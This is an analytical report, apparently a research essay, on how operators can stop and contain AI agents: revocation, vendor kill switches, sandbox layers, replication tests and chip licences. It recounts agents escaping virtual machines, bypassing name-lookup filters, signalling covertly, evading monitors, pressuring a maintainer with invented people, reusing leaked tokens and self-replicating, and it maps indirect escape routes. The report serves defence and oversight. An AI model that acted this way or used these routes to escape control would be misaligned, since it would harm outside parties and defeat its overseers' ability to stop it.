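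Checking every request with the issuer stops an agent fastest, but it slows the work. If each check took 50 milliseconds, a job with 10,000 requests would take about eight minutes longer. The service also needs a rule for requests made while the issuer is unreachable. Refusing them means an outage stops every agent, while accepting them gives a revoked agent its access back until the outage ends.

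*Provable Authority* proposes setting the maximum age of an answer according to the risk of the action. A service might accept an answer a few minutes old before letting an agent read a log, but require a fresh one before a payment. This seems the most practical of these options, because it limits the delay and the dependence on the issuer to the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Issuers can also notify other services as soon as they revoke something. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a standard for doing this in near real time, with expiry as a fallback if a notice does not arrive.

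The same paper suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. A credential good for 20 operations permits at most 20 more after the order to stop, however long the revocation takes to arrive. This suits fast agents better than a time limit does. But a long job would need new credentials often, and even one operation may do serious damage.

### Keeping the stop out of the agent's reach

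None of these controls is reliable if the agent can change it. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to some of the company's systems. If the company's only shutdown mechanism had run on those systems, the agents could have interfered with it.

One precaution is to give the agent no credentials that would let it edit the blocklist, turn off the gateway or alter the logs. The other is to administer the stop separately, with its own accounts and machines. Otherwise an agent that gains administrator access to the systems it works on will also gain control of the stop.

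Many companies use a single identity service to confirm who every person and program is, which can undo the separation. Suppose agents get their tokens from this service and engineers need it to log in to the kill switch. If the service breaks down, the engineers are locked out, while agents with unexpired tokens can keep running. Worse, an agent that took control of the service could give itself a new identity that nobody has blocked and lock the engineers out.

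A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several controls at once. Suppose two stops each fail independently once in 100 attempts, so that they fail together about once in 10,000. If both also need an identity service that is unavailable one time in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000 (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011). The shared service makes a complete failure about eleven times as likely, although each stop looks almost as reliable as before when tested alone.

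A company can reduce this risk by keeping an emergency account that does not use the shared identity service and can trigger at least one stop, such as shutting down the server through the cloud operator. This account is valuable to an attacker, so the company should store its password offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

### The kill switches on sale

The security firm CrowdStrike announced its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. Two months earlier, its product chief, AJ Shipley, had said the company had no kill switch in the form customers might expect, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s Falcon Guardian shrinks an AI agent’s blast radius* (2026). CrowdStrike claims a security team can now terminate an agent where it runs, stop it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network.

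The same announcement says the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the computer where the agent runs. CrowdStrike's *Secure AI agents everywhere they operate* describes the current switch as a way to cut off access to chosen models and providers through a gateway, and lists stopping agents by type as "coming soon". So the version on sale appears to block model calls, which may affect every agent that uses the blocked model through that gateway. Being able to terminate a single agent on the machine where it runs would be more useful.

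MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, makes broader claims. Its *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* promises that an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, either at once or after current work finishes. MuleSoft also says that the order to stop works even if the agent tries to evade it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

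MuleSoft's technical documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower control. It blocks one agent's access to models, and only through gateways that the customer runs itself. An administrator must apply the blocking policy separately to each model connection, and any connection without it stays open. The policy recognizes the agent by an exact match on its identifier, which comes from the customer's identity service. The claim about evasion therefore depends heavily on how well the customer protects that service.

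JetStream Security released its kill switch in July 2026 to solve the problem of shared keys. According to the company's *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026), each agent gets its own revocable permissions in place of the provider's key, so an administrator can disable one agent without affecting the rest, or halt many agents or the whole platform. JetStream claims that a disabled agent "can no longer act anywhere" from its next request. This can be true only of requests that need JetStream's permissions. The switch would not stop a script that is already running or revoke a password the agent obtained elsewhere.

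All three vendors leave the decision to a person, so the seconds-long response times they advertise are counted from when somebody clicks. Okta's switch is manual too, and the company advises customers who need a faster response to set up their own alerts. At least one smaller product, Trust3 AI's, has a switch that can trigger automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*.

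Without independent tests, a buyer must rely on the vendors' claims about how quickly these products work and how often they fail. JetStream Security's *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* discloses that CrowdStrike's investment fund backs JetStream, so the two companies are also not entirely separate sources.

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) uses a benchmark called KILLBENCH to study whether text placed in web pages or tool results can induce an agent to halt. This approach could help a defender who has no access to the agent. But it works only if the model responds to the text, which makes it closer to a stop request than to the gateways that these companies sell, so KILLBENCH does not fill the gap.

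### Knowing which agent to stop

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, thinks vendors are concentrating on the easier problem of stopping an agent. He told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop", and knowing it in time. Parnes has a commercial interest in this argument because Mitiga is also a vendor. But OpenAI's experience on 19 July supports him, because the alarm did not show its responders which workload to stop.

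Anthropic's own tests also suggest that detection is unreliable, which matters because operators can't use a kill switch against an attack they haven't noticed. Axios reports that the company's monitoring missed 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The figures are from a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and the monitoring may have improved since.

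Detection also depends on how customers set it up. MuleSoft's tool detects nothing until an administrator adds at least one rule. By default, it waits an hour before repeating an alert about the same problem with the same agent, so if the person on duty misses the first alert, the next may come too late.

Parnes probably underestimates how hard it can be to actually stop an agent. OpenAI took days to find the last known copy even after it knew which models to stop.

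## Cutting an agent off from networks and other systems

Responders who don't yet know which agent is causing trouble can sometimes use isolation controls to limit what every agent can reach. These controls work best when the operator sets them up before a run. Cutting an agent's connection does not recall messages it has already sent, delete data it has copied to other systems or close accounts it has opened there.

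In 2026, agents at several organisations reached outside systems during tests or training that their operators had meant to confine to a simulation. Some had internet access by design, some had it by mistake, and others found a gap in the controls. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent found such a gap on 20 September. It resumed training on 1 October without live internet access.

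### Layers of isolation

Operators usually combine several layers of isolation, each of which rests on assumptions that may turn out to be false:

| Layer | What it keeps the agent away from | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Process boundary, such as a container | Other programs and files on the same machine | The shared operating system has no flaw the agent can exploit; nobody has given the container extra permissions |
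| Virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) | The real machine underneath, and other virtual machines on it | The software running the virtual machines has no such flaw; the shared hardware carries no signals between them |
| Outbound network rules | Every address that is not on an approved list | The rules cover all kinds of traffic; approved services do not pass the agent's requests on |
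| Separate accounts and data | Systems and records for which it has no credential | Permissions are narrow and up to date; no other usable credentials are within reach |
| Fully disconnected environment | Everything outside | Nobody has overlooked a connection; staff check whatever they carry in or out |

A container or virtual machine protects the computer the agent runs on, but does little to protect systems the agent can reach over a network. The billing agent could delete records even if its virtual machine had no flaws, because the company gave it a connection to the database and a password. Giving it a copy of the database instead would protect the real records, as long as the agent could not reach the original.

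Virtual machines are usually a stronger barrier than containers, but capable models can find flaws in them too. While its training was paused in September, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to signal one another through a shared processor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in several virtual machine products and now monitors for agents that try to cooperate.

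Network rules also depend on software. The same agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, that could let an attacker run code on affected systems, including some that use Envoy, a program many companies use to control network traffic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security risk, but that no new version came out at the time. A company could therefore have installed every available update and still had the flaw.

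Separate accounts fail when permissions are too broad or out of date. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four allied countries give the example of an invented company that connects a scheduling tool to its customer-support agent and gives the tool broad access. An attacker takes over the tool, and the agent keeps relying on old permission checks instead of making new ones. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company hasn't properly separated its agents. Checking permissions at every request would have limited what the attacker could do through the tool, and better separation would have limited the spread to other agents.

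A fully disconnected environment offers the most protection, but working in one is laborious because someone has to supply every tool and document in advance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating AI data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he questioned whether the added security would justify the cost. His doubt is reasonable for a company's whole research programme, but a company could still run its few most dangerous tests at one disconnected site.

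### Indirect paths to the internet

An agent that is blocked from opening websites may still reach the internet through an internal service that has its own access. To establish that the agent is isolated, an operator has to rule out every chain of permitted connections from the agent to the outside, including chains that run through other machines.

An agent cut off from the internet can sometimes still reach it through a package store. The store keeps copies of software libraries so that programs inside a company can install them without going to the internet, but it often fetches new versions from outside. The agents at OpenAI got online in July by having a package store send requests on their behalf. It is safer to fill the store in advance and disconnect it from the internet before any agent starts.

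An operator may leave name lookup open while blocking other traffic, because most networked programs depend on it to turn the name of a website or server into a numerical address. But if the lookup service has no record of a name, it may forward the request, and any information in it, to servers outside the company. An operator can reduce this risk by allowing lookups only for approved names.

Operators want logs of an agent's actions stored where the agent can't alter them, so the agent's machine has to send data across the boundary. The logging service may forward that data to another company for analysis, and the agent could use log entries to send messages to other agents that can read them. The service should let agents add entries but not read or change stored logs, or choose where the logs go.

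An agent that uses a provider's model needs a connection to the provider. That connection can also give the agent web access, because some providers offer models that can search the web from the provider's own servers. An operator who approves the connection may allow this without realising it.

The risk that an agent has an unnoticed way out grows with the number of services it can use. Suppose, for illustration, that it can reach 20 services and each has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of providing a way out. The chance that at least one does is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). A short list of approved services is therefore safer than a long one. The list also needs regular review, since services change after approval.

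### Isolating an agent that is already at work

When an operator isolates an agent before a run, the agent has not yet had a chance to leave anything outside the boundary. An operator who isolates a running agent in an emergency has to find out what has already crossed the boundary.

Suppose the billing agent has been running for three hours when an engineer blocks all outbound traffic from its server. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the agent may keep its open connection to the database until the engineer closes that too. Any password it has copied to another system still works, and any account it has created there still exists. Any customer records it has uploaded to a file-sharing site are still there.

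Messages and instructions the agent has already sent also stay in effect. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that if the agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, somebody has to find out whether the payment is pending, has gone through or can be cancelled. Notes the agent has left for other agents may prompt new activity hours later.

A hurried block can also cut off the connection engineers use to manage the server, so they can't check what is running or kill the agent's process. They need a separate management connection that the agent cannot use.

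The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to isolate agents in this way in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines. They responded far faster than OpenAI had earlier that month, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

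By then, one agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent had also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but it had to work with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted.

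Some of what agents left behind helped other agents. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI's (2026) post on outside tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left in public view. Shutting down the first agent's server would not have cancelled that token. Responders therefore have to revoke the credentials an agent has created or exposed, as well as the ones it was using.

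### Why the boundaries failed

These incidents had different causes, and each cause calls for a different remedy:

| Incident | What the operator intended | Why agents reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, July | Agents would use the internet for tools and attack only a simulated network | AISI deliberately allowed open internet access |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models, reported in July | No internet access | Someone had set up the test environment wrongly |
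| OpenAI's ExploitGym tests, July | No internet access | Agents exploited flaws in the package store |
| OpenAI's training run, 20 September | Access only to a stored copy of the web | An agent found a gap in the filter on name lookups |

AISI gave agents internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

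Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual rate. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents built on what it left behind. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions.

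None of the agents tried to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. The boundary around AISI's systems held, but it did not protect people on the open internet. Nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and concedes that it did not reconsider soon enough. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

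Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had told the models that they were offline, but a mistake had left them connected. The invented target of one exercise happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found there. Irregular has identified no effects beyond that site's own data.

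Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of the company's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, and all of them would still have needed checking after Anthropic isolated the model. Reports have also attributed incidents at Meta and Google to misconfigured tests.

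A misconfigured test is not always easy to tell from an escape. OpenAI calls the September gap a misconfiguration, but the agent searched for a way round its restrictions, whereas the model in Irregular's test seems to have treated its actions as permitted. Training models to respect boundaries might prevent behaviour like the September agent's. It would not help a model that has wrong information about where the boundary is, so the operator has to check the connections before the run.

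### The September incident and how the pause ended

The agent in the September training run had to find information about a person from biographical clues. OpenAI had replaced the live web with a stored copy. When its search tool returned unrelated results, the agent guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, found that benchmark in the stored copy and searched it for the answer. Developers therefore need to check offline environments for test answers and other material, such as passwords, that agents should not have.

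The agent then tried to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's controls blocked the direct request, but the agent got past the filter on name lookups and received an answer to a test question. It sent 18 more questions the same way, four of which asked how to get wider web access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

OpenAI's safety case for the run, its argument that the run was safe, wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop took about five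 times as long as the rule allows.

Training had not prevented this behaviour either, although OpenAI says its reward signal correctly penalised it. The company abandoned training that model. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further security testing.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after adding blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the September access, and restricting name lookups to a limited list. It now trains its most advanced models entirely on stored web pages, and lets agents communicate only with approved agents. It intends to keep them offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that the company has not described those safeguards.

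Before the restart, the teams of attacking agents found no route to the internet that they "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to OpenAI, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This is encouraging, but there may still be routes that are difficult to exploit or that monitors would notice. If agents used a route that monitors noticed, safety would depend on how quickly somebody stopped the run.

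Outside reviewers have reason to be cautious about the monitors too. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified the fixes.

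A ban on internet access suits training better than ordinary use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. But customers often want an agent because it can use live websites and send messages, so operators of these agents have to rely on narrower permissions.

### The UK's advice on sandboxes and the link to the model

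The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August, a month before the September incident. It recommends always running agents in sandboxes and, where possible, blocking every network connection the task doesn't need. If a list of approved connections doesn't give enough control, a company can route traffic through an intermediate server (a proxy) that holds unusual requests until a person approves them. For particularly risky work, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance.

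Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a four-level scale for network restrictions, ranging from an agent with unrestricted access to one with no external network access and a locally hosted model. A similar scale for computing equipment runs from no separation between the agent and other work to dedicated hardware. The NCSC also warns that agents may find flaws in these restrictions, and advises using several layers of controls and checking their settings regularly.

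These measures address the causes of this year's failures fairly well. Blocking connections by default would have restricted AISI's agents, and regular checks might have caught Irregular's mistake. The advice to use several layers preceded OpenAI's similar remedy in September. But a company can follow all of this advice and still overlook an indirect path, and the NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace it.

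The NCSC says operators should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately in an emergency. It warns that this may take more than ending the agent's process, and recommends controls that can quickly restrict network access and disconnect the agent from the infrastructure running its model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency also advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model service separate where possible.

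Breaking the link to the model is especially useful when responders don't know which server an agent is on, because they can cut off every agent that uses the model in one step. OpenAI did something similar after the July attack, when it stopped its most advanced models from producing output for any research-cluster run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

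The effect of a network block depends on where the model runs. If the billing agent's model is at a provider's data centre, blocking all outbound traffic also cuts the agent off from its model. If the model is on the company's own network, the same block may leave the agent working normally inside the boundary. In that case, an operator who follows the NCSC's strictest network level needs a separate way to cut the link between the agent and the model, which is easier if they run on different machines.

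The NCSC also suggests making it easy to trace agents' traffic to its owner, for example by using internet addresses that outsiders can look up. Traceable traffic would have helped Hugging Face in July.

The NCSC suggests that organisations first run autonomous agents during office hours, and move to nights and weekends only once their controls have proved effective. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday, and the September incident happened on a Sunday. AISI's evaluation also began on a Saturday, and triggered no alarm until the following Tuesday.

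## Copies that the operator does not control

An operator can kill a process or block its traffic only on a machine it controls or one whose owner will help. A model's weights are files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's help or knowledge. The developer can withdraw the model from its own service, but it can't recall weights that other people hold.

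In laboratory tests, some agents can now copy a model onto another machine and start it there. Nobody has shown that an agent can do this and keep running under realistic conditions. Chips that stop working without regular permission could shut down some copies that developers can't, but the most secure version of these chips is only a design.

### Who can still stop a copy

| How the copy got there | Who can stop it | What the developer can do |
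|---|---|---|
| The developer put it on a cloud provider's or customer's machines | Whoever runs the machines | Close accounts, or require the provider or customer to withdraw the model if the contract allows it |
| Someone downloaded openly released weights | The person running that copy, or that person's cloud operator | Take down its own download page and ask others to stop |
| A person or an agent copied the weights without permission | Whoever controls the machine, once somebody finds the copy | Help to trace the copy and ask the machine's owner or the authorities to act |

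Models that customers use through an online service are the easiest to withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

The episode shows that a developer can cut off all its customers at short notice, though the control it used was much less selective than the order called for. It doesn't show that every copy stopped running, because developers also run copies internally. The checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July was one of these internal copies.

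If the weights are on a customer's own servers, the developer depends more on the customer to shut the model down. The developer could keep the weights encrypted and supply the key each time the model starts. Withholding the key would prevent a restart, but a copy already in memory would keep running until somebody ended its process.

A developer has almost no control over a model once its weights are openly released. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that users can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals and disable separate monitoring, and that the developer can't patch flaws found later because it no longer hosts the weights. Users could presumably also train away a model's tendency to comply with shutdown.

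Each copy of an open model is an ordinary program on somebody's computer. If the billing agent used one on a rented server, the company or its cloud operator could shut it down in the usual way. But nobody can stop all the copies at once. This independence also has benefits, as Hugging Face found when it used an open model to investigate the July attack.

A stolen copy is harder to find because the thief has a reason to hide it. The owner of a hijacked machine can switch it off, but first has to notice that something is running there. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

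### What replication tests have measured

To spread without human help, an agent would have to obtain a model's weights, find computing power, start a copy there and keep it running. AISI tests these skills with the RepliBench benchmark, in which models attempt tasks such as buying computing power from a cloud provider or passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

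The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at starting a copy and keeping it running. An agent has to do all of these in sequence without being caught. If it succeeded 60% of the time at each of four stages, independently, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). AISI noted that its tasks were simplified, and it considered the models it tested unlikely to replicate in the real world.

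In a more recent paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling models to break into a machine, copy a model and its harness there, and start them. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and its later Opus 4.6 in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0% and its later GPT-5.4 in 33%. A successful copy could go on to attack another machine.

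Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied the weights of Qwen, an open model. Their own weights are on their developers' servers, so these results aren't evidence that either model could steal itself. But an agent with no access to its own weights could still leave behind a working agent that its developer can't switch off. Qwen models also copied themselves. One with 27 billion weights succeeded in 33% of attempts and needed only one specialised chip.

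Palisade's targets were easier to hack than most real ones. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that the researchers deliberately gave the targets security flaws and supplied the models with suitable tools. One expert quoted in the article called the result "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads by itself.

The size of a model's weights is another obstacle to copying it. One set of weights in the experiment took up about 119 gigabytes, and the largest models need far more. Sending 119 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about 16 minutes, and a company that monitors its network would have a good chance of noticing. A developer can improve its chances of noticing a transfer by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that store its weights. At one megabyte a second, sending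 the same weights would take about 33 hours.

Copies also have to survive. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) uses 203 tasks to test whether an agent can keep a foothold on a machine it has already entered. Current agents struggled to do so reliably, and the machines' built-in defences reduced their success further.

How quickly defenders remove copies matters as much as how often the copying works. A group of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it:

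new copies per copy = targets tried before removal × chance of success at each target

For the number of copies to grow, each copy needs two attempts at Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, or four at GPT-5.4's 33%. If the chance of success against ordinary, maintained machines were 1%, each copy would have to try more than 100 targets before anyone removed it. No study has measured that chance, so the laboratory figures can't show whether or how fast a real outbreak would spread.

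### Small models on cheap devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on household devices with poor security, such as smart appliances and unbranded Android TV boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. GLM-5.2 is an open model, so no one would have to steal it to use it this way.

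Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that a model with nine billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, but that small models could become able to replicate by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in this, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He is right that running a small model on a cheap television box is a long way from a security crisis. But the result weakens the argument that models are too big to spread, at least for small models. A network of such boxes would have no central point to switch off,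 so defenders would have to clean or disconnect the devices one by one.

Researchers still disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative because the two studies it assesses have conflicting results. Both studies date from 2025, so the rating doesn't cover Palisade's or Anthropic's later results. Its main criticism also applies to those results, since neither shows an agent acquiring resources, avoiding detection and continuing to spread against realistic obstacles.

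### Chips that need permission to run

A chip-level off-switch would not require finding each copy. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed "operating licences" in 2024. As Axios describes the idea, an AI chip would run only while it had a valid licence. The issuer could stop a chip by not renewing its licence.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. It puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works as follows:

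1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a long random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs that number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. If it is valid, the block increases its allowance.
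5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block halts the operation.

The random number stops an owner from using an old licence twice. The secret key never enters the chip, so nobody can extract it by taking the chip apart. The chip is also off by default, because an authoriser cannot reliably send a stop signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection.

Expiring licences would be a slow way to stop an agent. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network fault doesn't shut down legitimate users. If a licence lasted two days, an agent could keep working for up to two days after the authoriser decided to stop it. At the average rate of the July attack, a group of agents could take about 7,800 actions in that time. A licence also limits the number of operations rather than hours, so it could last longer on a chip that worked slowly.

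Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make every user more dependent on the authoriser, as with agents' access tokens. Cutting the power would be faster where somebody can reach the building. It would also reset the allowance to zero, so the chips would need new licences before running anything again.

The switch also stops whatever the chip is running, whether that is a rogue agent or a hospital's image analysis. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular weights or approved workloads, but leaves this to future work.

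### Tampering and control of the keys

To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of its security blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker with precise enough tools might alter one block, but would have to repeat the work thousands of times on each chip. Petrie also recommends using several different block designs, so that a flaw in one design would not unlock the whole chip.

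The weakest point may be the secret key used to issue licences, which is kept outside the chip. Anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences, and the chips would be permanently disabled if every copy were destroyed. Backups reduce the risk of destruction but create more copies that could be stolen. Petrie therefore proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, storing the keys in secure hardware, and requiring several independent organisations to cooperate to issue a licence.

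Suppose five organisations hold parts of the key and any three of them can issue a licence. A thief would need to steal three parts to issue one, and the chips could keep running if two parts were lost. But stopping a chip would take three refusals, since any three willing organisations could keep renewing its licence. If all five had to agree, any one of them could shut down every chip by refusing.

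A government could abuse that power by using it against a rival country or a company it disliked, and the owner of the chips would have no technical way to appeal. The order of June 2026 suggests how such disputes might go. Perez notes that the US government cited national security but disclosed no specific finding, and that Anthropic argued no harm had been shown. With chip licences, a similar order could affect computers whose owners had no dealings with the company. Petrie's design does not specify who should make such decisions.

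### Chips already in use

The design would not affect the chips people already own, even if manufacturers adopted it tomorrow. Petrie expects designing and making new hardware to take years, and replacing the old chips to take longer. The paper cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had the blocks, the old chips would still supply a quarter of the total after 20 months, and they could run today's models as well as they do now.

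*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggested a quicker option, adding licensing through firmware, the basic software built into a chip. The paper estimated that chips with certain common security features might support this within a year, and that the H100 appeared to have those features. Physical attacks could defeat the licensing, though applying them to thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive. Firmware licensing relies on a few protections that an attacker could concentrate on, and the later design is partly a response to this weakness.

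Neither design would catch every copy. The embedded off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, which would affect someone trying to train or run a very large model. It would do little against a small model that needs only one chip, or that runs on television boxes with no AI chip.

No one has shown how well these switches work. Petrie reports no prototype of the embedded design. CNAS says versions of licensing technology already exist but need strengthening against sophisticated attacks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed basic questions as unresolved, including how secure the existing protections on AI chips are and how to detect tampering without slowing the chips. CNAS also thinks countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all the chips included the mechanism.

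### From one data centre to the whole internet

If no chip-level switch exists, the remaining option is to cut the power or connections that the copies depend on. The damage grows quickly with the area covered:

| Action | What it could stop | What it could miss | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off one data centre | The copies running there | Copies elsewhere; weights stored on its disks | Interrupts every other customer there |
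| Cut power to a region | Most copies in the region | Sites with backup power | Homes, hospitals and businesses lose power |
| Shut down the global internet | Much of the copies' spread and coordination | Copies already running; private and satellite links | Disrupts finance, public safety and essential services |
| Set off nuclear explosions in space | Some unshielded electronics and power grids | Shielded equipment and backups | Widespread damage and a risk of nuclear war |
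| Release AI tools to attack the copies | Copies on machines the tools can reach | Copies that outwit the tools | The tools might themselves get out of control |

Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines the last three options. He chose them because the United States might be able to use them quickly, worldwide and on its own. They are for an extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and it relies on reasoning and published figures rather than experiments.

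The internet was built to keep working when parts of it fail. More than 1,500 exchange points connect its networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes. Vermeer thinks that controlling the main US network companies might cut the United States off from the rest of the world. A global shutdown would also require controlling many foreign companies.

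He considers it more practical to disable the central servers for name lookup. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them headquartered in the United States. Lookups would mostly keep working for about a day because other computers store copies of the records. An AI could also use numerical addresses instead of names. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to remove its remaining copies without the internet to coordinate.

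The nuclear option relies on an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse inside to about a tenth of its strength, so data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that if authorities can identify specific targets, they would do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region.

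He finds AI tools somewhat more promising, but they are still speculative. One kind would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would find and delete its copies. A tool restricted enough to stay under human control might be too weak to win. A kill switch would make the tool easier to remove afterwards, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

Vermeer therefore prioritizes preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand, which would allow many local shutdowns instead of one global one. That seems right, because local shutdowns do much less damage, but they depend on knowing where the copies are. *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue agents, in which a key need was identifying who was behind the attack.

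### Where a developer's assurance ends

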